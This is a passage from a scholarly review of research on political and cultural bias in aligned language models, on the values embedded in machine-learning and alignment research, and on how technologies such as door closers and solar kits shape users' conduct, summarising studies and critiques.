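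The instructions for carrying out the order focus more on results. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their contracts for language models. Agencies also had to give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must measure and disclose political bias. An agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own mandatory procurement rules in May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

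Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious weakness because the result depends so much on the test. A vendor could choose a test, a language and a way of asking that place its model near the political centre, without changing the model.

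OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of their own models in late 2025, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on Hall's blog, Free Systems. Each company assembled a set of political prompts, ran its models on them and had AI models grade the answers. OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of bias. Anthropic's goal is "even-handedness", and it has released its test as open-source code. Later that year, its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported even-handedness, whether the model offers opposing perspectives, and how often it refuses. These evaluations are closer to ordinary use than a quiz is, because they grade how an assistant handles a political request rather than which option it picks.

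Hall considers the evaluations serious but objects that each company used its own models as judges. If training gave a model a political lean, it may not detect the same lean in an answer. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of American readers. An assistant could therefore score well on its maker's test while many users think it takes sides.

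Hall wants companies to add ratings by users and independent evaluators. Democrats, Republicans and independents might all welcome the result, since each group gave higher quality ratings to answers that readers rated as unslanted. Telling a model to be neutral also made its answers seem less biased. But Harrison notes that a habit of neutrality could favour the status quo, and Hall advises companies to decide which values they will not be neutral about.

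A company's stated aim cannot replace such tests. Musk has promised to make Grok politically neutral, and xAI has presented it as an alternative to "woke" AI. But when Hall, Westwood and Grimmer repeated their study with models released by late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models.

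## Whose culture do aligned models reflect?

Most of the studies of political lean compared models with the parties or voters of one country. But people worldwide use the same assistants, and an answer that sounds moderate in Berlin may sound radical in Amman. Researchers therefore also measure cultural skew, the difference between the views a model expresses and those of people in a particular country. If the choice of raters and example answers shapes a model's opinions, then tuning by American companies, mostly in English, should move models towards American views, even if nobody intends it.

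### A survey and a map

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic put 2,556 questions from two international surveys to a version of Claude. They compared its answers with those of people in each country, much as Santurkar and colleagues had compared models with groups of Americans. The model's answers were most like those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its pretraining text was mostly English, and its raters were mainly North Americans.

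On some questions the model was more one-sided than any country. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers closer to that country's overall, but sometimes the answers relied on stereotypes. For example, about 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 74% when asked how a Russian would respond.

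*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compares five OpenAI models with countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which has two axes based on ten survey questions. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. All five models were near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, for example, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

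Telling GPT-4o to answer as a person born and living in Jordan reduced that distance to 0.36. Such prompts improved the fit for 71 to 81% of the 107 countries and territories, depending on the model. But the prompt for Finland increased GPT-4o's distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

Neither study shows that tuning caused the skew. Tao and colleagues had no base models for comparison and could only speculate about the training text, the English prompts and human feedback as possible causes. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled.

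### Does tuning add the skew?

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares nine open models at different stages of training. It uses 245 survey questions to measure how much closer each model is to American opinion than to opinion in six other countries. Meta's base Llama 2 model was 0.3 points closer to American than to Jordanian opinion, and the tuned version was 4.5 points closer. For China the difference rose from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, but the tuned version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The other models showed similar trends, but the differences for Germany and Australia did not change significantly. The shifts are small, but they go in the direction we would expect from the design of the tuning.

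Ryan and colleagues also tested how well the models understand different kinds of English. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about it. Before tuning, accuracy differed by about one percentage point between American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Tuning improved accuracy for all three groups, but most for Americans, and the largest gap grew to 17.1 points.

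Pretraining may have produced some of this disparity. The base models guessed only about 5 to 8% of the words, which left little room for a gap to show before tuning. Either way, the tuned model works worse for Nigerian speakers. But tuning improved reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, apparently because about 13% of one supposedly English dataset was in other languages.

Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Starling, one of the assistants, on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filling in different countries as the answer. On average, it scored 99.4% of other countries below the United States, and its ranking closely matched an American opinion poll. But Starling itself did not show the same preferences. They suggest this was because the tuning prompts did not ask about countries.

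More recent work measures how much variety tuning removes from models' answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents, covering their country, age, religion and outlook, and had the models predict each person's answers. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers, and 0 means the model predicts the same answer for everyone. The table follows one model family through its training, with the five Western countries in one column and the seven others, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and China, in the other.

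| Training stage | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (Tulu 3) | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After the final reinforcement learning stage | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The gap opened when the model learned from example answers, and preference tuning hardly changed it. If this is typical, it might explain why varying the amount of RLHF made so little difference to Claude. The base model's answers varied more than people's do, so some of the variety that tuning removed may have been noise. The base model also received a plain-text prompt instead of a chat, but neither fact obviously explains why so much more variety disappeared for Kenyans than for Germans.

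GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar gap, but a model from Alibaba's Qwen family had almost none, so the base model matters too. Tuning also doesn't push every model towards the same values. *Whose Norms?* (2026) looked at how models weigh personal preferences against cultural norms, and found that tuning moved Llama towards personal preference but made the DeepSeek and Mistral models follow cultural norms more.

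A defender of the neutrality thesis could reply that a default does little harm if users can ask for another perspective. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested this by training three models to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism against collectivism. Each training question offered two reasonable actions in an everyday situation. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out.

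With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. They mostly failed because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed the requested view, and only rarely because they recognised it but didn't follow the instruction. The same effect appeared later in answers the models wrote in their own words. Dierking and colleagues trained on one-sided data to isolate the effect, whereas commercial tuning mixes many aims, so we cannot infer how much of this ability current assistants have lost. But the experiment shows that training that gives a model a default view can also make it harder for the model to express a different one.

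### What survives a change of format

The main challenge to this research is that a model's survey answers can change with the format of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models the same questions while reversing the order of the options, or asking for the number of an option instead of its text. These trivial changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

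They also found that a few cultural dimensions predict the rest poorly, for humans as well as models. When a model was prompted to answer as people from a given country, its answers were further from human answers than those of people from different countries were from one another. Tao and colleagues found more encouraging results, but they averaged over ten wordings and reduced the answers to a position on two axes, which can hide errors on individual questions.

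In one case, Khan and colleagues tested a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o showed unequal preferences when it was forced to favour one country, but when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) helped show how much of the map study's result holds up by repeating the study with 12 models, including Chinese ones. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in its self-expressive half when asked in a neutral tone.

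The models' exact positions were much less certain. In 42% of valid model-question combinations, the variation from random sampling and rewording exceeded the differences between models. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units. GPT-4o's 0.20-unit distance from Finland therefore means very little, while its 4.10-unit distance from Jordan is larger than any shift that tone produced.

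Studies using other measures also give mixed results. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models, but no order made them match people's choices. When the prompt specified Japan, the models suggested slightly lower restaurant tips, though tipping at all is rude there. Durmus and colleagues found that asking in Russian did not bring Claude closer to Russian opinion, whereas *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that changing the prompt's language significantly improved how well the models' answers fit opinion in the matching country.

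The evidence therefore still supports the broad direction of the skew, but not rankings of the countries a model most resembles. Comparisons between stages of training are somewhat more reliable than a single measurement of a model's position because the questions stay the same, although a base model may react differently to their format. This criticism applies least to the dialect result, because each game had a correct answer and the models did not have to express an opinion.

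### "Bias" and "positionality"

All these studies need a reference point to compare models against, and *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word "bias" tends to hide it. Bias is deviation from a standard, so every claim of bias implicitly assumes one. The law can supply that standard for a hiring system, but when someone asks a chatbot about marriage or religion, there is no decision to audit and no agreed answer to deviate from. Calling the reply biased suggests that an unbiased one exists and that developers could return to it.

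*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already proposed "cultural trends" as a less negative term. Murray-Rust and colleagues go beyond renaming and borrow "positionality" from feminist theories of knowledge, which hold that people always know things from some social position and become more objective by declaring it. Social scientists write positionality statements for this reason. For a model, the question becomes what position its outputs come from, rather than how far they deviate. Murray-Rust and colleagues reject the companies' suggestion that the outputs come from no particular position, and also a philosophical proposal that they come from every position because the model has absorbed so much of human culture. Particular people chose its training text, rated its answers and wrote its specification.

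Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model's position as building up in layers: the training text, the tuning, a company's hidden instructions to the model (the system prompt), the application, and the conversation itself. At each layer they distinguish the creators' position, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour that results. Van de Poel's distinction between intended and realized value covers the two kinds of behaviour but not the creators' position. Murray-Rust and colleagues also note that statements about creators mostly concern people with little power, such as annotators, while companies describe their own part in abstract terms.

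They consider two objections. The first is that giving a model a standpoint may seem wrong, because it has no life experience and cannot answer for what it says. They reply that people treat its output as speech and often trust it too much, so it is useful to ask where the output comes from, without treating the model as a person. The second is that scholars developed the concept to help marginalised people gain credibility, and it is now applied to corporate products. They answer that they use it to question these products' unearned credibility.

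### What an engineer would do

An engineer who thinks in terms of bias picks a reference population, measures how far the model's answers are from that population's, and trains the model until the distance shrinks. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows a drawback of this approach. Six small models fine-tuned on survey answers from 14 countries all matched people's answers better afterwards, but their answers differed much less between cultures than before. On a measure of this difference, real people score 37.9, while the models scored at least 17.5 before the training and below 11 after it. The models had learned to give the most common answer more often than people do.

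Ziaei found the same when fine-tuning Tulu 3 on the World Values Survey. The fine-tuned model was the most accurate in the study, but it kept only 11% of the variety in Nigerians' answers. This is partly due to the scoring. If a description of a person does not determine that person's answer, the best single guess is the most common answer, so a developer who rewards correct guesses also rewards the loss of variety.

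Balancing the training data may not correct a skew, because the result also depends on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on controlled mixtures of opinions from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. On questions that the training covered, the models ended up more skewed than their data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture removed the skew, but direct preference optimization on the same mixture left models close to where they had started.

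It is harder to decide which gaps to close. Ziaei's fine-tuned model and GPT-4o each had to predict whether survey respondents think a man is ever justified in beating his wife, and both predicted "never" for all 1,544 of them. Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never. This is an error in a simulation of Kenyan opinion, but few people would want an assistant's own advice corrected to match. An engineer cannot tell from the size of the gap whether the model is simulating opinion or giving advice.

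An engineer using positionality would treat a model's default position as the result of decisions and record who made each one, from the choice of text to the system prompt. Ryan and colleagues had already asked developers to report on the whole alignment process, including who the annotators were. The engineer would also check whether the model can still adopt other positions on request. Dierking and colleagues found that training a model only to recognise which answer fits which view restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default unchanged. For questions on which several views should appear, they propose stating a target for how often each view appears and training the model to earn a high reward while staying near that target. Someone still has to set the target, and whom to consult is a question for value sensitive design, but outsiders could at least see the target and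 object to it.

Disclosure is also easy to make without fixing anything. A company could announce that its assistant reflects a Californian perspective and do nothing for the Nigerian user whose English it misunderstands. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that "bias" works where an outside standard exists, and a guessing game with a correct answer provides one, so engineers should close that gap. "Positionality" is the better word for opinions, but Khan and colleagues' criticism still applies, because a statement of a model's position is also a claim about measurements. The evidence would let a developer say that GPT-4o's answers fall on the self-expressive side of the map, but not that the model thinks like a Finnish person.

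## What values does alignment research itself carry?

Statements about who shaped a model mostly concern its annotators, as Murray-Rust and colleagues observed. But annotators work within methods that researchers devised. Researchers decide which problems deserve a paper and which results count as progress, and developers tend to adopt the methods that did well by those standards.

A field's papers are a good place to look for such standards because authors, who need to persuade reviewers, stress the qualities they expect reviewers to want, such as a higher score on a standard test. A "value" here is a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope. Even Pitt could accept that research has values in this sense, because the researchers are the ones who endorse them. Showing that these values affect the techniques requires more evidence.

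### What machine learning papers count as success

This line of work began with *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021). The team studied the 100 most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every value presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added others as they found them, for a total of 59 values. They also recorded how each paper justified its topic, whether it discussed possible harm, and who employed and funded its authors.

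| Value | Papers that promote it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent mentioned no social need, and only 4% rigorously explained how the work would meet one. One paper discussed possible harm and another mentioned it, although the sample included work on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

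Birhane and colleagues argue that researchers define the values in the table, which look purely technical, in ways that favour the powerful. Performance usually means accuracy averaged over test examples that all count equally, so a model can score well while failing people who rarely appear in the data. Researchers praised efficiency in most of the papers, but they valued needing few resources in only 15% of those. In the rest, they mostly wanted to train larger models or use more data. Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%.

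The point about averages is sound, and reward models similarly pool the judgments of raters who disagree. The counts don't fully support the conclusion about power, since an efficient algorithm also helps a small university laboratory, whatever its authors intended. And when a short conference paper doesn't mention harm, that shows what its authors thought reviewers expected, but they may still have considered the harm.

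Annotating papers for values also involves judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences. Their kappa for which values a paper contained was 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement matters less for values found in nearly every paper or in none, because those results do not depend on a few borderline sentences.

In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) reduced the scheme to ten values so that they could cover more papers. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, then used word lists to detect the values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. On sentences held back for testing, the word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

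Papers on computer vision stressed performance, generalization and novelty, much as in the earlier study. Operating systems researchers stressed efficiency and performance, while those in human-computer interaction were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty. *Research Borderlands* (2025) has since reused the ten values to compare how research communities write. Birhane and colleagues warned that automatic methods miss subtly expressed values, so the differences between fields may partly reflect vocabulary. Still, if communities within computer science do value different things, alignment researchers may also have values of their own.

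### What carried over to alignment

Alignment researchers have good reason to depart from the wider field. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most machine learning research tries to show what a system can do on average, whereas alignment research has to show that certain failures will not happen. For alignment research, the cases that matter are the 0.1% of tests in which a system misbehaves, even if it behaves well in the other 99.9%.

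To see whether practice has changed, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five habits. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent check of its central claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. One person coded the papers, and ten are too few to estimate most of these shares. Still, the pattern suggests that alignment researchers are fairly open about uncertainty but do not yet routinely check one another's work.

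The larger study is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026), which Birhane co-wrote. It examines what alignment researchers think values are. The team collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT. They ranked the 576 by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two people read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology.

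The team had assumed that papers about value alignment would engage with human values. They added a question about whether a paper defines or describes values only after a first reading showed how few did. The table gives the main results and how often the annotators agreed.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no particular group whose values the model should follow | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
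| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Uses utility maximization | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Describes values "thinly", without social context | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Utility maximization means choosing whatever scores highest on a single numerical measure of benefit. Only 9% of the papers based values on principles instead of preferences, and 3% described values "thickly", as part of the lives of the people who hold them.

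Smart and colleagues conclude that alignment research has an implicit theory of value taken from economics. On this theory, values belong to individuals, stay the same over time and can be seen in what people choose.

Problems with annotator agreement weaken this conclusion. Smart and colleagues report that agreement averaged around 85%, but the rates they list average about 70%. Two annotators agreed about half the time on whether values are static or change over time, so we can learn almost nothing from the 53% figure.

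Even the 79% is less reliable than it looks. Two people who each answered "no definition" for a random 79% of papers would agree on about 67% of them, and the annotators' actual agreement was only modestly higher, at 75%. The finding probably still holds. If 79% is the share of all annotators' answers, then both annotators found no definition in roughly two thirds of the papers, and at least one found none in about nine tenths.

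Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Smart and colleagues write that 29 of the 94 papers stated how many people judged the model's answers, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. But if 29 papers were the other 23%, there would be about 126 papers with human raters. One of the figures may count annotators' answers instead of papers.

The choice of papers matters more, because the team picked the four starting papers and all four are about learning from human preferences. Unsurprisingly, most of the work citing them uses preferences too. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that maximization is an inherent part of RLHF, so the 87% largely measures how many papers use this family of methods and does not show that their authors believe people maximize utility in their lives.

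The sample also ends in 2024, and practice has since changed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards stating values in ordinary language, in constitutions and model specifications. A study of papers from 2026 would probably find more principles, though not necessarily more definitions.

An independent review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), supports the finding about definitions. It covered 172 papers, most of them found by searching a general database of research up to November 2023, so the sample did not depend on four starting papers. The reviewers found that definitions of value alignment were "diverse and often shallow", and that authors used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. Research on which values to choose was rarer than technical work and mostly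 stayed abstract.

One person coded these papers, and McKinlay and colleagues do not say how many lacked a definition. But two reviews with different samples found the same vagueness, so that finding is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

### What an audit of preference data can find

Researchers who never define values still train models on data that people judged, so the data might reveal the values that their papers leave out. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to find these values. They drew up seven categories of value from journals of philosophy, ethics and science studies, and hand-labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's public preference dataset. They then trained a classifier to label all of that dataset and two others.

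Of the hand-labelled examples, 37% fell under "information seeking" and 31% under "wisdom and knowledge". Justice and the rights of humans and animals came last, with 3%. The classifier put justice and rights at 1.76% of Anthropic's data and less than 0.2% of the other two datasets. These small shares are uncertain because the classifier was wrong in 16% of the cases people checked. Obi and colleagues conclude that the data favour useful information over social and democratic values.

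The labels seem to describe what users asked about, not what raters approved of. In one example under "wisdom and knowledge", a user asked which branch of the military has the most personnel. The assistant answered that the United States military does, which names no branch, so it is hard to see what wisdom a rater could have endorsed.

The comparison between preferred and rejected answers supports the same conclusion. The classifier found wisdom and knowledge in 33.84% of the preferred conversations and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights in 1.76% of both. A reward model learns from the difference between the two, so it does not push the assistant toward or away from a value that is equally common in both. The classifier may also have missed the replies the raters were comparing, because it processed at most 128 words or word fragments of each conversation, and the two conversations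 in a pair differ only in the assistant's last reply.

The audit is still useful for showing which subjects the data covers. If few conversations concern rights, raters have few chances to express a judgement about them, and the assistant's behaviour on that subject will depend on what it learned elsewhere. Obi and colleagues also found preferred answers that plainly should not have won, including one that went along with a user who wanted to make society less beneficial to women. But to find out which values the raters rewarded, an auditor has to compare the two answers in each pair or, as Revel and colleagues did, measure how each feature changes the reward model's score.

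### Value judgements inside the results

Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values, such as accuracy and simplicity, which are signs of truth or knowledge, from non-epistemic ones, such as justice and safety. Almost everyone accepts that non-epistemic values influence which topics scientists study, but philosophers disagree about whether they also have a place in the results. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that they enter the results of empirical alignment research, and more so than in most sciences.

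One argument relies on what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls "mixed claims", which are empirical claims containing a term that cannot be defined without a value judgement. The claim that a policy raises well-being is an example, because a researcher has to decide what well-being is before measuring it. Anthropic's researchers made a mixed claim when they reported that they could train a model in specialised skills "without any degradation in alignment or performance", because whether that is true depends on what counts as aligned.

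Dung shows that the definition of helpfulness can change how well RLHF appears to work. Users may give low ratings to long, careful answers because these take effort to read. Someone who thinks such answers are often the most helpful will conclude that RLHF is worse at making assistants helpful than the ratings suggest.

The other argument, from the philosopher Heather Douglas, is that researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends partly on which error would be worse. Calling a dangerous system aligned is usually worse than calling a safe one misaligned, and companies rely on such findings when they decide what to release.

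One objection is that researchers can separate facts from value judgements by making conditional claims, such as that *if* "harmless" means whatever these crowdworkers preferred, then this method makes the model more harmless. Readers can accept that claim without accepting the definition. Dung replies that researchers rarely write this way. None of the abstracts of the studies Dung discusses identifies an assumption as ethical. Anthropic's researchers said that relying on their crowdworkers' own reading of "helpful" and "harmless" was enough for studying "technical alignment", but they did not present their main results as depending on that choice.

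This is a fair criticism of how researchers write, but it does not show that alignment research has to be value-laden. The InstructGPT paper stated in one sentence whose preferences the procedure had aligned the model with. Dung accepts that conditional claims would help with the most important assumptions, but not with all of them, because a paper that listed every assumption would be unreadable and researchers would need values to decide which ones to list.

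Dung and Birhane et al. disagree about how far values shape the rest of machine learning. Dung regards work on accurate image recognition as much less value-laden than alignment research, because "accurate" is not a moral term. Birhane et al. reply in effect that someone still chose to count every image equally. Dung is talking about reports of a model's accuracy, which can be true whatever one's values, while Birhane et al. are talking about the decision to pursue average accuracy, which benefits some people more than others. In alignment research, values affect both the judgment that a model is aligned and the decision to pursue that kind of alignment.

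Dung proposes that researchers state their most controversial assumptions and discuss them with other disciplines and panels of citizens. Dung also wants more public funding, because the companies leading alignment research have commercial reasons to present their work favorably. But Dung would not let public opinion decide everything, since many researchers entered the field out of moral concern and should have some freedom to act on it.

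### Preferences as a stand-in for values

The most developed criticism of the field's reliance on preferences is *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They distinguish four assumptions that researchers often make together:

- People act, roughly, to maximize the satisfaction of their preferences.
- A rational agent maximizes expected utility, the average benefit of an action weighted by how likely each outcome is.
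- Aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to all four. Their objection to the first is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a record of choices leaves out. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a career before relationships, a choice that looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. A list of choices therefore doesn't distinguish an addiction or a passing fad from a considered commitment. It also makes moral disagreements look like differences in taste. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, a dataset records the two rankings but none of the reasons that might have changed someone's mind.

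Another problem with a single score is that it assumes people can trade off all their values against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this assumption for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs, but not for a general assistant. They would align a general assistant with the standards of its role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. On this view, a rater would judge whether an answer meets an agreed standard, not simply which answer is more appealing.

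Many researchers would reply that they use preferences as a working proxy and have no theory of value. One of the papers in Smart and colleagues' sample supports them. Burns and colleagues, writing about using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, said that nobody needs to settle what human values are before aligning a model well enough to avoid egregious catastrophes.

This reply has considerable merit. Training needs a signal, and people can compare two answers far more easily than they can write down everything they value. The argument about catastrophes is also sound, though limited, because nearly every moral view condemns a system that kills large numbers of people. The critics have less to offer in practice. Edelman and colleagues want structured models of value that record reasons and relations between values, but describe these as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

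The reply also answers Smart and colleagues' claim that anyone who adopts the economic framework *necessarily* believes that values are individual and unchanging. A city can count cars to decide which roads to widen without believing that only traffic matters. But if it counts nothing else, pedestrians will get the same roads as if the city did believe that.

Edelman and colleagues point out that researchers who call preferences a proxy still have to make value judgements. Researchers could ask people to make endless comparisons, so they have to select a few. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, they have to ask about cases in which telling the truth is unkind or keeping a promise requires a sacrifice, and they can pick these cases only if they already have some idea of what integrity is. They therefore rely on a partial theory of value when they choose their prompts,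 though this doesn't show that they need a complete one.

Written principles also have this problem, since someone still has to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues point out that an AI moderator may ban members of a minority for using a slur that they have reclaimed. A document that explains the reasons for its rules, as Anthropic's now does, gives the model more guidance in such a case, but its writers still decide which reasons to include.

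A researcher who uses a proxy should also be able to say what it stands for and when it would mislead. Economists who use income as a proxy for welfare can check it against health or life expectancy. An alignment researcher could check whether people still prefer the same answer after a day's reflection, or after hearing the reasons of someone who chose the other one. Researchers would at least have to report who the raters were and what question they answered. Ouyang and colleagues described their contractors in some detail, but most of the papers Smart and colleagues read did not even report the number of raters.

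## How do assistants shape what their users do and judge?

The choices that researchers and raters make reach the public through an assistant's replies. Besides informing people, a reply can affect whether they apologise, whom they blame and what they send under their own name. Akrich, Latour and Verbeek studied how objects influence people in similar ways, but they wrote mainly about lamps, doors and medical scanners, so it is unclear how much of what they found applies to a machine that answers in words.

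### Scripts and the people who rewrite them

Akrich (1992), in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, argues that designers build assumptions about users, such as their skills, tastes and motives, into a product. These assumptions form the product's script. Some scripts are easy to read from the object. A two-handled hoe from Angola, for example, suits women who carry children on their backs. Other scripts become visible only when users do not fit them.

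Akrich's main case is a solar lighting kit for developing countries, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp. A French government agency wanted to promote new energy sources and help French solar cell makers find a market. The kit's designers tried to make sure nobody could break it. They used non-standard plugs and sealed batteries to prevent tampering, fixed the length of the wires because long ones waste power, and left out a separate switch because it might give people a way into the circuit.

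In Africa, users of the lighting kits found that the wires did not fit rooms of different sizes and that nobody outside the capital sold the right lamps or batteries. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach. The contractor who installed the kits told people not to call a local electrician.

Nobody meant to exclude these users, and each decision made sense on its own. But the designers tried to satisfy the agency and the governments that would receive the kits as gifts, and the people who would live with the lamps had no say. Akrich had not noticed the plugs in Paris. She saw why they mattered only when she compared the designers' imagined user with the people she met. She had already argued in *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (1987) that a technical object is the relationship between a device and its uses, so studying only the designer's plans or only the users' habits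 is not enough.

Users can also change a script. Solar systems of this kind contain a device that cuts the current when the battery runs low, because the designers did not trust users to ration their own electricity with a meter. In French Polynesia the device sometimes cut the power while people were watching television, and they telephoned the electrician. The electrician grew tired of evening repairs and wired in a fuse that let customers bypass the device until morning.

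### Handing a duty to a thing

Latour, who worked out this vocabulary with Akrich, was interested in duties that people pass on to objects. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), he discusses a door in Paris that visitors kept leaving open in winter. The people in the building could try to train every visitor, or pay a porter, who might fall asleep. They could also fit a mechanical door-closer, delegating the porter's duty to a machine. Latour suggests finding out how much a device does by imagining the work that people would have to do without it.

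The door closer in turn requires certain behavior from people, which Latour calls prescription. A strong spring closes the door reliably, but the door hits visitors who do not know to hurry. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but Latour's young nephews and his grandmother could not push the door open unaided, and it hinders anyone carrying furniture.

Latour's seat belt example shows people and engineers responding to each other. He tried to drive without his belt but gave in after twenty seconds of the alarm. He then had mechanics disconnect the sensor, and engineers came up with a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. He ends up behaving well, but he credits the driver, the car, the engineers and the police together, rather than only himself or only the car.

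Hotel managers have a similar problem with guests who walk off with room keys. Some guests return them when asked, more do when there is a written notice, and still more do when the manager attaches a heavy metal weight to the key. The weight works by making the key a nuisance to carry, not by convincing guests that returning it is considerate. Keymolen adds that the weight makes it easier for the hotel owner to trust guests with keys.

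Some philosophers have concluded from cases like these that artifacts are moral agents. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, agrees that people and things can enforce the same rule, as a police officer and a speed bump do. But a speed bump cannot deliberate about right and wrong, and nobody holds it responsible, so Brey prefers to call artifacts "moral factors". This is also the safer term when discussing an assistant's effects on its users, because it keeps attention on the people who delegated the duty, whether or not a model can be an agent.

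### How a scan changes a pregnancy

In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) combines the idea of a script with the work of Don Ihde, an American philosopher who studied how instruments change perception. He argues that technologies mediate between people and their world in two ways. They invite some actions and inhibit others, as scripts do. They also amplify some aspects of reality and reduce others. An infrared camera, for example, shows whether a tree is healthy but loses most of what we would see with the naked eye.

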